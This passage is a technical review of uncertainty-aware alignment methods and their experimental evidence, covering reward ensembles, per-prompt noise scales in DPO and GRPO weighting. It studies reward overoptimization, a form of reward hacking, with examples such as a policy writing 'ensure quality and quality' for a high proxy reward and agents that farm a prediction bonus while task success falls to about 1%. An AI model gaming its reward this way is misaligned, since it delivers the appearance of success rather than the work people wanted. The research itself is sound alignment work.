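*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* tries to make the ensemble members differ. Its method, UP-RLHF, adds a term to the reward model's loss that favors adapters whose matrices span more independent directions. In one experiment, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy was trained to summarize Reddit posts, and a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model scored the summaries. Optimizing the ensemble's average score caused significant overoptimization even with the diversity term, but subtracting a multiple of the scores' standard deviation from that average eliminated it.

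The diversity term also affected how early the uncertainty rose. In an ordinary adapter ensemble, uncertainty rose quickly as the divergence from the reference policy went from 0 to 50, so it barely separated good responses from the overoptimized ones that appeared between 50 and 100. With diverse adapters, it rose gradually over the whole range. The paper warns that the penalty can be too conservative about good answers that differ slightly from the training data.

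Yang and colleagues tested their Bayesian penalty in best-of-N selection, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of only 70 million parameters. They drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. When they selected responses with the ordinary reward model, the gold reward began to fall at large N. The penalty considerably reduced this decline. An ensemble without the penalty also clearly beat the single reward model, and adding the penalty improved the results further.

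They also give an example of what goes wrong without such protection. After long reinforcement learning, a policy asked to name a company that gives back to its community wrote mostly variations on "ensure quality and quality." The proxy reward was 7.1, while the gold reward was −0.9.

Their formula for combining ensemble members assumes independent errors, so it understates the uncertainty when the members share mistakes.

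Zhang, Ton and colleagues penalize the policy's average behavior instead of each response. Their method, AdvPO, imagines an adversary who can change the reward model's final layer within a confidence region. The adversary tries to make the policy's responses look as bad as possible compared with a set of reference responses, such as answers that annotators marked as good. The resulting penalty is

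b√(gᵀ M⁻¹ g),

where g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of the reference responses. The adversary must use the same final layer for every response, so movements in opposite directions can cancel out. This makes AdvPO less pessimistic than penalizing each response, but it also means that AdvPO doesn't control the pressure on any particular prompt. A large movement on the ferry notice could go unpenalized if an opposite movement on another prompt offset it.

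In an experiment with 7-billion-parameter policies and a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model, the embedding measure rose as the gap between proxy and gold rewards widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models didn't show this steady rise on Reddit summaries, and neither did an ensemble of five. Zhang, Ton and colleagues then trained reward models on human preferences and used GPT-4 and human annotators to compare the resulting policies. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost. Most of the remaining comparisons were ties.

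| AdvPO's opponent | Dialogue: won / lost | Reddit summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 36% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| Same uncertainty measure, penalizing each response | 36% / 25% | 67% / 30% |
| Ensemble of three smaller reward models | 43% / 31% | 77% / 20% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 37% / 31% | 74% / 17% |

Much of AdvPO's advantage on summaries came from the reference responses. It beat the version without them by almost as much as it beat ordinary PPO. Comparing AdvPO with PPO that also used reference responses better isolates the effect of uncertainty, and that margin was 16 points on summaries instead of 57. The ensemble in the table was also at a disadvantage because its reward models had 3 billion parameters each, while AdvPO's had 7 billion.

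### The chance of ending up worse

Banerjee and colleagues begin with a plain factual answer about who created Superman. Their ten reward model heads, trained on the same data with the same settings, gave it widely different scores. A policy trained on any one head's scores might end up worse than the reference policy, and they look for the update that makes this least likely.

Suppose each score equals the true reward plus normal noise with variance σ², which can differ between responses. Let v be the change in each response's probability that a training rule would make if the scores were exact. For small updates, the chance of ending up worse than the start is

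Φ(−z), where z = (Σ v · r) / √(Σ σ² · v²),

r is the true reward, and the sums run over responses. The numerator is the true improvement and the denominator is the noise, so the safest rule maximizes the ratio between them. That rule changes each response's probability in proportion to

(R − c)/σ²,

where R is the noisy score and c is the average score for the prompt, weighted by 1/σ². An equivalent approach is to replace the KL limit with a limit on Σ σ²(π − π₀)², so that changing the probability of an uncertain response uses up more of the budget. This is the diagonal case of what the paper calls a covariance-weighted trust region. The general version also allows for correlated errors.

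For example, suppose three responses have scores of 3, 2 and 1 and variances of 4, 1 and 1. The average c is 1.67, and the changes are in the ratio 1 : 1 : −2. The first response gains only as much as the second, despite its higher score. If all the variances were equal, the ratio would be 1 : 0 : −1.

Unlike a variance penalty, this rule reduces the pressure on a whole prompt. If every response to the ferry notice has the same large variance, the rule divides the entire update by that variance. This can have a much stronger effect than the reliability weight. If the true reward variance is 1 and two prompts have noise variances of 0.01 and 1, their reliability weights are 0.99 and 0.5, a ratio of about two, while dividing by the noise variance gives a ratio of 100. The rules differ because Banerjee and colleagues minimize the chance of any loss, however small, while the reliability weight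 is chosen to maximize the average gain.

Their best-known figures come from a simulation without a language model. A policy starts out choosing among three responses with equal probability, and the least valuable response has the noisiest score. Over 1,000 random draws of the scores, ordinary optimization left the policy worse than it started 39% of the time. Taking the known variances into account reduced this to 0.15%, which presumably comes from a fitted curve, since 0.15% of 1,000 draws is 1.5 draws. The example favors the more cautious method because the most uncertain response is also the worst one.

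In larger simulations, with 50 to 1,000 responses, the chance fell from 16–19% to 5–7%. Subtracting a multiple of the variance instead did not help when the coefficient was small and made results worse when it was large. The rule's performance also depended on the quality of the variance estimate. In a setting where ignoring uncertainty failed 3.4% of the time, the rule failed 0.8% of the time with exact variances and 2.3% with estimates from five ensemble members. With estimates from three members, it failed 5.2% of the time, which was worse than ignoring uncertainty.

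The exact rule does not work when individual responses have extremely small probabilities, so the language-model experiments use an approximation called risk-aware policy optimization (RAPO). RAPO replaces the reward in PPO with (R − c)/σ² and keeps the usual KL penalty. Each run used one of twenty heads as the reward and the other nineteen to estimate the variance. A run counted as a failure if its average gold reward on 128 prompts was no higher than the reference policy's.

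| Policy | Divergence limit | Ordinary PPO failed | PPO with variance penalty failed | RAPO failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.5 | 16% | 16% | 15% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8 | 38% | 37% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | 28% | 27% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 64% | 62% | 5% |

The Qwen results are striking, but there are reasons to be careful with them. The heads chose the human-preferred response only 58.6% of the time on average, so ordinary PPO was optimizing a very poor reward. The paper also reports 20 samples in the text but 60 to 69 in a table. When Banerjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with five heads instead of twenty, ordinary PPO's failure rate at the tightest limit rose from 28% to 48%. Ordinary PPO doesn't use the variance, so something besides the quality of the uncertainty estimate must have changed.

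RAPO also departs from the theory in a way that could reverse its effect. It samples one response per prompt, so it can't compute c for each prompt and uses the batch average instead. Suppose two responses to a hard question both score 2 points below that average, with variances of 1 and 4. RAPO gives them −2 and −0.5, which favors the more uncertain one. Sampling several responses per prompt would avoid this but take more compute.

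*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), a related paper by the same researchers, trained 80 policies with each method and found that the gold rewards of the variance-aware policies varied less. However, its algorithm multiplied the KL penalty by σ², while ordinary PPO used a coefficient of 1. The variance-aware policies therefore had a stronger KL penalty wherever the variance exceeded 1, and policies that stay close to the same starting point will resemble each other. RAPO rescales its scores to keep the balance between reward and KL penalty comparable.

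### Comparing uncertainty across prompts

Most of these studies introduce one uncertainty estimate and then test it by training a policy. *RewardUQ* directly compares uncertainty estimates from ensembles of heads, ensembles of LoRA adapters, dropout in a DPO-trained model, and Bayesian last layers. It trains the reward models on 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, starting from language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and uses RewardBench for the final evaluation.

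The framework measures accuracy as the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. It also puts an interval around each response's score and counts a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. In its simplest form, the ranking score is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident. If half the correct predictions and a quarter of the wrong ones are confident, the score is 0.25. The version used in the experiments also gives some credit for accuracy. To measure calibration, the framework groups predictions by their predicted probability and compares each group's average probability with how often its predictions were correct. It does the same for the upper and lower bounds on the probability.

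No method was best in every setting, and the size of the language model and its starting weights mattered most. Bayesian last layers had the best ranking score in most settings, but ensembles of heads scored higher on one of the three training sets. Both methods freeze the language model, and both did much better when they started from Skywork-Reward-V2, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Adapters and dropout did better when they started from a general-purpose model. The results of earlier studies that compared uncertainty methods on a general-purpose starting model may therefore reflect the starting model more than the methods. Gains from size tapered off, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models. The paper includes no policy training, so it doesn't show whether a better ranking score leads to less overoptimization.

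To set the pressure on each prompt, a team needs an uncertainty estimate that ranks prompts correctly, and neither kind of measure guarantees one. The estimate's overall scale is less important because the team can adjust β to compensate. Calibration can be perfect without any ranking. Suppose a reward model is right 95% of the time on half the prompts and 65% on the other half. If it assigns 80% confidence to every prompt, its calibration error is zero, but the team can't use that confidence to decide where to reduce the pressure. The ranking score can be positive even if the reward model assigns the same uncertainty to every response, because larger reward gaps are usually more reliable.

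Which uncertainty a team measures also matters. Banerjee and colleagues computed the variance among their ten heads both for the preferred response's score and for the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores.

| RewardBench category | Average variance of the score | Average variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
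| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

Policy updates depend on gaps, so the relevant measure is the variance of the gap, in the second column. It is 26 times as large for ordinary chat as for reasoning prompts, so a team that used it would put less pressure on chat. A team that used the variance of the score, in the first column, would instead put slightly less pressure on reasoning prompts. Much of that variance comes from heads that score everything higher or lower than the others do, which doesn't affect the gaps.

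Even the gap variance measures only agreement, and all ten heads use the same features from one frozen language model, so their close agreement on reasoning doesn't prove that they are right. A team could test this by collecting new labels on prompts with similar predicted gaps and checking whether the reward model makes more mistakes where its uncertainty is higher. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also focuses on comparisons, but it checks whether small changes to the reward model's parameters could turn a response's advantage from positive to negative.

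### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Reducing the pressure on the ferry notice limits the harm from a bad score, but it also prevents the policy from learning to translate the notice better. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, look for a better score instead. They use a fast reward model to compare the policy's responses in pairs, and send the pairs it is uncertain about to a large language model that reasons before it decides. The training algorithm computes advantages from both sets of comparisons.

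This saves money because most pairs never reach the judge. If a judgment costs 50 times as much as a reward-model score, judging every pair costs 50 times as much as scoring every pair, while scoring every pair and judging only the most uncertain tenth costs 6 times as much. Xu and colleagues report that, at equal cost, sending the judge the most uncertain pairs gave significantly higher accuracy on reward-model benchmarks than sending it random pairs. The method also improved the policies they trained.

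Routing uncertain pairs to a judge works better when the prompt is unfamiliar to the reward model than when people disagree about what makes a good answer. A judge that reads Faroese can supply knowledge the reward model lacks, but it has no special authority on whether a wedding toast should tease the groom. Routing also depends on the same uncertainty ranking as per-prompt weighting. If a reward model confidently overrates long answers, those pairs won't go to the judge. A team could also send the judge a small random sample of confident pairs to estimate how often the reward model is confidently wrong.

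## Adjusting the pressure on each comparison in direct preference optimization

DPO trains the policy directly on labeled pairs, so it produces no separate score that a team could shrink or send to a judge. Any adjustment has to go into the loss for each comparison. Dividing the reward gap by a noise scale q inside that loss slows the policy at first but lets it move further in the end, so it is a poor way to reduce the pressure on a noisy prompt.

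### First updates and final gaps

Let Δ again be the amount by which training has changed the log-odds of one response over another, starting from the reference policy. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer y₁ and the dataset records that share. If the loss divides the reward gap β₀Δ by q, the gradient pushes Δ upward with a force of

(β₀/q) · (0.75 − σ(β₀Δ/q)).

Training starts at Δ = 0, where σ(0) = 0.5, so with β₀ = 0.1 the first push is 0.025/q. The push reaches zero when σ(β₀Δ/q) = 0.75, at Δ ≈ 11q.

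Dividing by q inside this loss is the same as lowering β by a factor of q. Raising β strengthens the initial gradient and shrinks the final gap.

| Setting | First push on Δ | Final Δ |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 0.025 | 11 |
| β = 0.1, reward gap divided by 4 | 0.006 | 44 |
| β raised to 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.7 |

When labels are split, β moves the points where training settles. But Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* that β does not move these points and only makes the loss steeper or flatter.

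But most preference datasets have one hard label per pair, so the push in favor of the chosen response is β · σ(−βΔ). This push never reaches zero, so Δ keeps growing until training stops. With β = 0.1, the first push is 0.05, and dividing the reward gap by 2 halves it. The undivided push shrinks faster as Δ grows, though, so the two are equal when Δ is about 18, and beyond that the divided loss pushes harder. Dividing by q therefore reduces the pressure on a noisy pair in a short run but can increase it in a long one. In a long run, the policy may also learn from similar prompts with opposite labels, which creates something like the 75–25 case.

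The effect of raising β also depends on how far a pair has already moved. Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the push from 0.045 to 0.080 on a pair with Δ = 2, but cuts it from 0.0047 to 0.0005 on a pair with Δ = 30. Two research groups could therefore both raise β, one to make updates more cautious and the other to make them stronger.

### Opposite settings for a close pair

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, raise β for caution. They set it for each batch with the formula

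β = β₀ · [1 + α · (average reward gap in the batch − running average)],

where α controls the strength of the adjustment and the policy's current weights determine the reward gaps. Batches with small gaps get a lower β, because Wu and colleagues regard close pairs as the most informative and want the policy to move further on them.

This is based on an experiment with Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains about 170,000 dialogues, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The two responses in the original pairs are fairly similar, and raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 on these pairs lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 42% to 33%. The researchers then widened the difference in quality by replacing each rejected response with one from a small fine-tuned model, and a higher β helped on the new pairs.

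β-DPO also samples 80% of each batch, favoring pairs whose gaps are close to the running average. On HH, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy won 51.5% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses after ordinary DPO and 57.1% after β-DPO. The changing β alone gave 55.2%, and the filter alone gave 53.4%.

Wu and colleagues got worse results when they gave each pair its own β, so these gains don't show that adjusting individual comparisons works. On a mixture with 40% wide-gap pairs, DPO won 29.2% of comparisons, the per-pair version 16.8% and the per-batch version 34.9%. They blame outliers, which received extreme values of β. Batch averages vary much less. If individual reward gaps have a standard deviation of 2, the average over 64 random pairs has a standard deviation of 0.25, so with α = 0.6 the batches' values of β would differ from β₀ by only about 15%. All pairs in a batch would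 also get the same β, even if one prompt asked for a wedding toast and another for a translation.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) sets β separately for each pair. Its method, ε-DPO, estimates how policies trained with a slightly higher and a slightly lower β would rank the two responses. It approximates both policies by mixing the outputs of the current policy and the reference policy, so it needs no extra training. If either the higher or the lower β would separate the chosen response from the rejected one more clearly, the pair gets that β.

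If the approximation were exact, this test would reduce to the sign of Δ, because a slightly lower β multiplies Δ by a number slightly above one. That helps if the policy has moved toward the label and hurts if it has moved away. ε-DPO therefore raises β mainly on pairs where the policy has moved against the label. Lee and colleagues found that the pairs with a higher β did have smaller average reward gaps. They call these pairs confusing and want larger gradients on them. A mislabeled pair would also have a small reward gap, so ε-DPO would increase its gradient too.

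β-DPO and ε-DPO are both meant to make the policy learn more from close pairs, but they change β in opposite directions. β-DPO lowers β, which weakens the early updates but allows a larger final gap, while ε-DPO raises it, which has the opposite effects. Which method puts more pressure on a close pair therefore depends on when training stops.

Some or all of ε-DPO's gains may simply come from lowering β overall. After each batch, the average of the pairs' β values becomes the new baseline, so small changes compound. If ε is 0.01, and 60% of pairs get the lower value and the rest get the higher one, β falls by about half over 400 updates. Comparing ε-DPO with ordinary DPO that applies the same decline in β to every pair would show how much of the benefit comes from treating pairs differently.

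### Hard pairs may have wrong labels

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, measure difficulty before training begins. Their policies answer questions about images and tend to mention things that aren't there. For each pair of answers, they compute one gap from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, and another from the log-probabilities that a multimodal language model gives the answers. They convert each gap to a number between 0 and 1, average the two with weights based on each model's accuracy, and add 1. They then multiply β by the result, so the easiest pairs get almost twice the β of the hardest.

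At first, the higher β gives easy pairs larger updates, which is the opposite of what Qiu and colleagues intend. But the policy learns easy pairs quickly, and once their gaps are large, the higher β shrinks their updates. On held-out pairs, the rewards for easy comparisons rose more slowly than under ordinary DPO. Removing 10%, 25% or 50% of the easy pairs gave less consistent results, perhaps because it also removed useful variety.

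Another experiment by Qiu and colleagues gives a reason not to apply the most pressure to the hardest pairs. They divided the data into quarters by difficulty and trained a separate policy on each. With the multimodal model's measure of difficulty, the policy trained on the hardest quarter mentioned absent objects in 46.7% of responses, compared with 42.3% for the next-hardest quarter. They attribute this to noisy pairs, including some in which the "rejected" answer was correct. With CLIP's measure, the hardest quarter did slightly better than the next-hardest (41.3% compared with 43.0%), so the result depends on the measure of difficulty.

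Liao and colleagues also keep more pressure on ambiguous pairs. Their method requires the chosen response to beat the rejected one by a margin, which is largest when the two responses fit the prompt about equally well according to the policy.

### Giving doubtful labels less influence

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) treats ambiguity as a reason for less pressure. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, estimates how reliable each annotator is, infers the most likely correct label and gives more weight to pairs with strong consensus. Huang and colleagues report better results on alignment benchmarks than widely used methods. Inferring a correct label makes sense when some annotators have missed a factual error, but not when they disagree about a teasing toast, which has no correct label.

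Adaptive preference scaling, which Hong, Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, relies on the policy's own predictions instead of a record of who voted for what. As Khorasani and colleagues describe it, each comparison gets its own scale s, which divides the reward gap and multiplies the loss:

s · [−log σ(βΔ/s)].

The multiplication cancels the effect of s on the first update, so with a hard label the first push is β/2 for any s. The final gap still depends on s. With a 75% preference and β = 0.1, it is 11s, so s controls how far the policy can move without changing how fast it starts. The value of s is also learned during training. The derivative of this loss with respect to s is the entropy of the predicted preference, which is highest at 50%. Minimizing the loss therefore reduces s most strongly on pairs where the policy's predicted preference is near 50%, which makes the final gap on those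 pairs smaller. A regularization term keeps the scales from collapsing.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single β with a distribution of values and uses the predicted probability averaged over that distribution in the loss. It draws on economic models of choice in which people differ in how sensitive they are to the same difference in quality. The method learns the distribution, which is either log-normal or gamma, during training.

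Using a distribution over β mainly affects pairs that the policy ranks strongly against the label. Suppose β is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18. At Δ = 0, the push is the same as with β = 0.1. At Δ = −40, ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 pushes almost as hard as it can, while the mixture pushes about a seventh as hard, because a surprising label is much more likely under the small β. This limits the damage from mislabeled pairs. However, the distribution is the same for every prompt, so two pairs with the same Δ get the same push, even if one concerns taste and the other concerns fact.

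Imai and colleagues found that the distribution stayed wider on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from different cultures, than on HH. They interpret this as evidence of more varied preferences. The performance gains were largest on PRISM, but the gamma version did much worse than DPO on HH.

The table compares the methods with published figures. In the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, a language model judge compares a policy's answers with reference answers. The figures here are adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers. The last row is a hallucination rate, so lower is better.

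| Method | Signal | Treatment of a close or ambiguous pair | Test | DPO | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | Average reward gap in the batch | Lower β | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3 8B | 40.4% | 43.4% |
| ε-DPO | Ranking at nearby values of β | Higher β | AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3 8B | 40.3% | 46.4% |
| Adaptive preference scaling | Reward gap | Smaller final gap | Dialogue | 53.4% | 56.0% |
| MixDPO, log-normal | Reward gap | Smaller push if the policy strongly contradicts the label | PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% |
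| MixDPO, gamma | Reward gap | Same as the log-normal version | HH, Llama-3.2 1B | 71.6% | 54.9% |
| DA-DPO | Gaps from two fixed models | Lower β | AMBER, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 35.7% | 28.0% |

Almost every row shows a gain, but the methods' developers reported these figures, and not all of them carry over to other data. Khorasani and colleagues reran two of the methods with an 8-billion-parameter policy on HelpSteer3. Log-normal MixDPO won 48% of comparisons with DPO, while β-DPO won only 9%, with answers more than twice as long. They had not tuned either method exhaustively, and β-DPO won 58% with a smaller policy on HelpSteer2, so the 9% probably reflects a failed run. The result also shows that an adaptive β can perform very badly with unsuitable settings.

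Some methods increase the pressure when the gap is small and others reduce it, because a small gap can come from a hard task or from divided readers. More pressure would help on the prime-number question, but on the toast it would only exaggerate a narrow majority. Most of these methods measure the policy's own gap, which is small in both cases. Votes from several annotators could distinguish the two cases, but of the methods here, only Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization uses such votes.

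### A noise scale for each prompt

Khorasani and colleagues come closest to scaling the pressure by an estimate of each prompt's noise. Their method, UNM-DPO, starts from the Bradley-Terry model with a noise scale for each prompt, σ((r₁ − r₂)/q(x)). This formula follows if Gumbel noise multiplied by q(x) is added to each response's reward and the annotator picks the response with the higher total.

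UNM-DPO also uses annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred the chosen response, from k = 1 to k = 3. In DPO with a fixed margin, the loss is −log σ(β₀Δ − k), so stronger preferences require larger reward gaps. The noise scale can go in one of two places:

advantage-only: β₀Δ/q − k

whole-residual: (β₀Δ − k)/q

In the advantage-only version, a strong preference is one that is large relative to the noise on that prompt, whereas in the whole-residual version it is a fixed difference in reward. The table shows the effect for a pair with k = 2 and β₀ = 0.05, the value used in the experiments.

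| Version | Noise scale | Δ needed to reach the margin | First push on Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | 1 | 40 | 0.044 |
| Advantage-only | 2 | 80 | 0.022 |
| Whole-residual | 2 | 40 | 0.018 |

Both versions weaken the first update on a noisy prompt. But the advantage-only version also doubles the gap needed to reach the margin, so with enough training it would move the policy further on prompts estimated to be noisy. The main runs on HelpSteer3 were too short for this to matter much. They used 150 updates of 128 pairs each, about half of the 36,299 training pairs, so no pair was repeated.

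### Fitting the scale with pilot policies

In an earlier experiment, Khorasani and colleagues trained the scale and the policy together. A larger q reduces the whole-residual loss whenever the policy falls short of the margin, as it usually does early in training. The scale ended up near its upper limit of 2 for almost every prompt, with an average of 1.99, so it hardly distinguished between prompts.

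UNM-DPO therefore fits the scale first. It divides the prompts into five groups and trains five pilot policies with fixed margins, each on four of the groups. Each pilot then supplies the reward gaps for the group it didn't train on. This out-of-fold step matters because a pilot could memorize the labels it trains on, which would make them look less noisy than they are.

A small neural network then predicts q from features of the prompt. It minimizes the average of

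log(1 + exp((k − b)/q)),

where b is the pilot's reward gap, plus a small penalty for departing from q = 1. The network keeps q between 0.5 and 2 with a geometric mean of 1, so it can only shift pressure between prompts. Once the scale is fitted, it stays fixed while the final policy trains.

The fit favors a larger q where the pilot falls short of the margin and a smaller q where it exceeds the margin. Annotator disagreement can cause a shortfall, but so can a hard task. On the prime-number question, a pilot that couldn't identify the right answer would raise q, and the final policy would get weaker early updates even though the label is perfectly reliable. A strong preference can also raise q. If the pilot's gap is 1.5 on two prompts and annotators rate the strength of preference at 1 and 3, the fit favors a larger q for the prompt rated 3.

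The identification theorem described earlier implies that known margins of 1 for A over B, B over C and A over C would determine q without these assumptions. Because the reward gaps in the first two comparisons add up to the gap in the third, adding the first two whole-residual scores and subtracting the third cancels the rewards and leaves −1/q. If the scores are 0, 0 and 0.5, the result is −0.5, so q must be 2.

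Such a calculation needs a loop of comparisons like this one, or the same pair with two different margins. After excluding comparisons of a response with itself, Khorasani and colleagues found that no prompt in HelpSteer2 meets the theorem's condition and only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3 do. The estimate of q therefore has to come from patterns across prompts.

Response length can also distort the scale, because a log-probability ratio sums over tokens and longer responses therefore tend to produce larger gaps. Suppose a pilot has learned two prompts equally well per token and reaches the margin exactly on responses of average length. On one prompt, all the responses are about that long. On the other, some are 50% longer and others 50% shorter, so the longer ones overshoot the margin and the shorter ones fall short of it. The shortfalls add more to the loss than the overshoots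 remove, and a larger q reduces both effects, so the second prompt gets a larger scale even though its labels are no noisier. Wedding toasts vary more in length than translations of a ferry notice, so they might look noisier for this reason alone.

Khorasani and colleagues prove that this can happen even when two prompts have the same average length. To address this, they divide each response's log-probability ratio by the number of tokens in the response, both when fitting the scale and when training the final policy. This version, ULNM-DPO-WR, uses the whole-residual loss.

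### Whether the learned scale helps

The main comparison used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 800 prompts from HelpSteer3, with Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge. The table shows how often each policy beat one trained with ordinary DPO, counting ties as half a win.

| Method | Noise scale | Wins over DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-margin DPO | Constant | 54.75% |
| UNM-DPO, advantage-only | Learned | 53.31% |
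| UNM-DPO, whole-residual | Learned | 55.81% |
| Length-normalized, whole-residual | Constant | 56.56% |
| Length-normalized, whole-residual | Learned | 65.31% |

The policies in the last two rows use the same margins and length normalization, so comparing them isolates the effect of the learned scale. In a direct comparison, the policy with the learned scale won 57.69% of the time (95% confidence interval 54% to 61%). On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, it won 21.6% of comparisons with GPT-4-Turbo's answers after adjusting for length, while the policy with a constant scale won 17.8%. The advantage therefore doesn't depend entirely on the Skywork judge.

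Without length normalization, the learned scale made little difference at this size. The scale for the whole-residual policy in the third row also came from 1-billion-parameter pilots. The learned scale seemed more useful with a 1-billion-parameter policy. There, the two versions of UNM-DPO won 56.9% and 55.9% of comparisons with DPO, while fixed margins alone won 50.6%.

These comparisons all use one training seed. The confidence interval accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for randomness in training, so another seed could give a noticeably different margin. Learning the scale also takes a lot of compute. The five 8-billion-parameter pilots took 1,133 updates in total, compared with 150 for the final policy. A team can reuse the pilots for later experiments and doesn't need them after training, but Khorasani and colleagues didn't compare the methods at equal total compute.

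### What the scale may be measuring

Khorasani and colleagues caution that the fitted scale need not measure annotation noise. It may also reflect task difficulty, unclear instructions or unexplained errors in the pilots. One of their experiments suggests that a scale doesn't have to track disagreement to produce a gain. They trained another scale to predict how much annotators' ratings varied on each pair, but its predictions from the prompt alone had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual variation on held-out prompts.

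They used this scale to train a 1-billion-parameter policy anyway, and it won 54.4% of comparisons with DPO on the 800 prompts, or 55.1% with a second training seed. These results are close to those of the scale fitted with pilots, so a scale containing almost no information about disagreement seems to help about as much. Shuffling the fitted scales among the prompts would be a useful control. If the policy still improved, the benefit would have to come from varying the scale across prompts rather than from matching it to the right ones.

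The appendices also include an audit of the strength ratings in HelpSteer3. The researchers held out one annotator's rating at a time, whenever all the others had chosen the same response. The held-out annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time when their average preference was weak and 100% of the time when it was moderate or strong. So the ratings predict agreement, but they can't separate the quality gap from the noise.

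The audit's counts for HelpSteer3 match what three annotators per pair would produce if 118 of the 2,467 pairs, about 5%, had a split vote. The share in HelpSteer2 was 24%, even under Zhang and colleagues' stricter definition. HelpSteer3 therefore seems to contain few contested prompts on which a noise scale could help. Khorasani and colleagues don't report win rates by prompt type or difficulty, so their results can't show whether the learned scale helped on contested prompts, on hard tasks or about equally on everything.

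## Weighting prompts in group-based reinforcement learning

The DPO methods add a noise scale to the loss. GRPO already divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, or reward spread. With a learned reward model, this division often shifts optimization pressure toward the wrong prompts.

Dividing rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2 by their standard deviation of 1.58 gives advantages of 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. A second group with rewards of 0.02, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.02 gets the same advantages, even if the reward model's typical error is 0.1, which makes its ranking of those four responses close to random.

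Standard reward model training gives two responses a smaller reward gap when annotators are more divided between them. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes this effect. If a group contains equal numbers of two responses, GRPO turns any gap between their rewards into advantages of +1 and −1, whether 88% of annotators agree or only 62%.

### Where a weight takes effect

Dividing the rewards on each noisy prompt by q(x) wouldn't restore the discount, because the spread shrinks by the same factor.

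Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, reports an extreme case. Language-model agents did household tasks in a text-based simulator. They earned 10 for success and nothing for failure, plus a bonus of at most 0.1 per attempt for predicting what they would see next. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus supplied most of the differences in reward, and GRPO's division by the spread of rewards in the group enlarged it into advantages of 7 or more. The agents became nearly perfect at predicting their surroundings, while their success rate fell to about 1%. Cutting the bonus to a tenth made no difference, but removing only the division restored the success rate to that of agents trained without the bonus. The bonus was misleading rather than noisy, but GRPO would enlarge a noisy reward in the same way.

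The weight therefore has to go on the advantage, after the division, or on the KL term. Multiplying a prompt's advantages by ¼ balances reward against divergence in the same way as multiplying its β by 4, but makes the updates smaller. Without a KL term, only the advantage can be weighted, and a smaller weight then slows the policy's changes on that prompt without limiting how far the policy can eventually move.

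The reward spread affects this balance too. At any moment, GRPO's objective for a prompt with spread s is

(average reward)/s − β · KL = (1/s) · (average reward − βs · KL),

so the division acts like a KL coefficient of βs on the original rewards. With the DeepSeekMath β of 0.04, the coefficient is 0.063 for the first group above and 0.00063 for the second. GRPO restrains the policy least where the scores differ least.

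### The difficulty bias

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, noticed this weighting in mathematics training, where rewards are 1 or 0. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.22 when p is 5% or 95%. Dividing by it gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong. They call this a question-level difficulty bias. They point out that reinforcement learning often normalizes advantages, but usually over a whole batch, which preserves the relative sizes of different prompts' advantages.

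Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right") subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the group's standard deviation. It also drops GRPO's division by response length, which penalized long wrong answers less than short ones.

The 2026 paper *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, by Bay and Yearick, shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update on a prompt always points from the average wrong response toward the average right one. GRPO multiplies the difference between the two by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards, and Dr. GRPO multiplies it by the standard deviation squared.

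| Correct responses out of 8 | GRPO multiplier | Dr. GRPO multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

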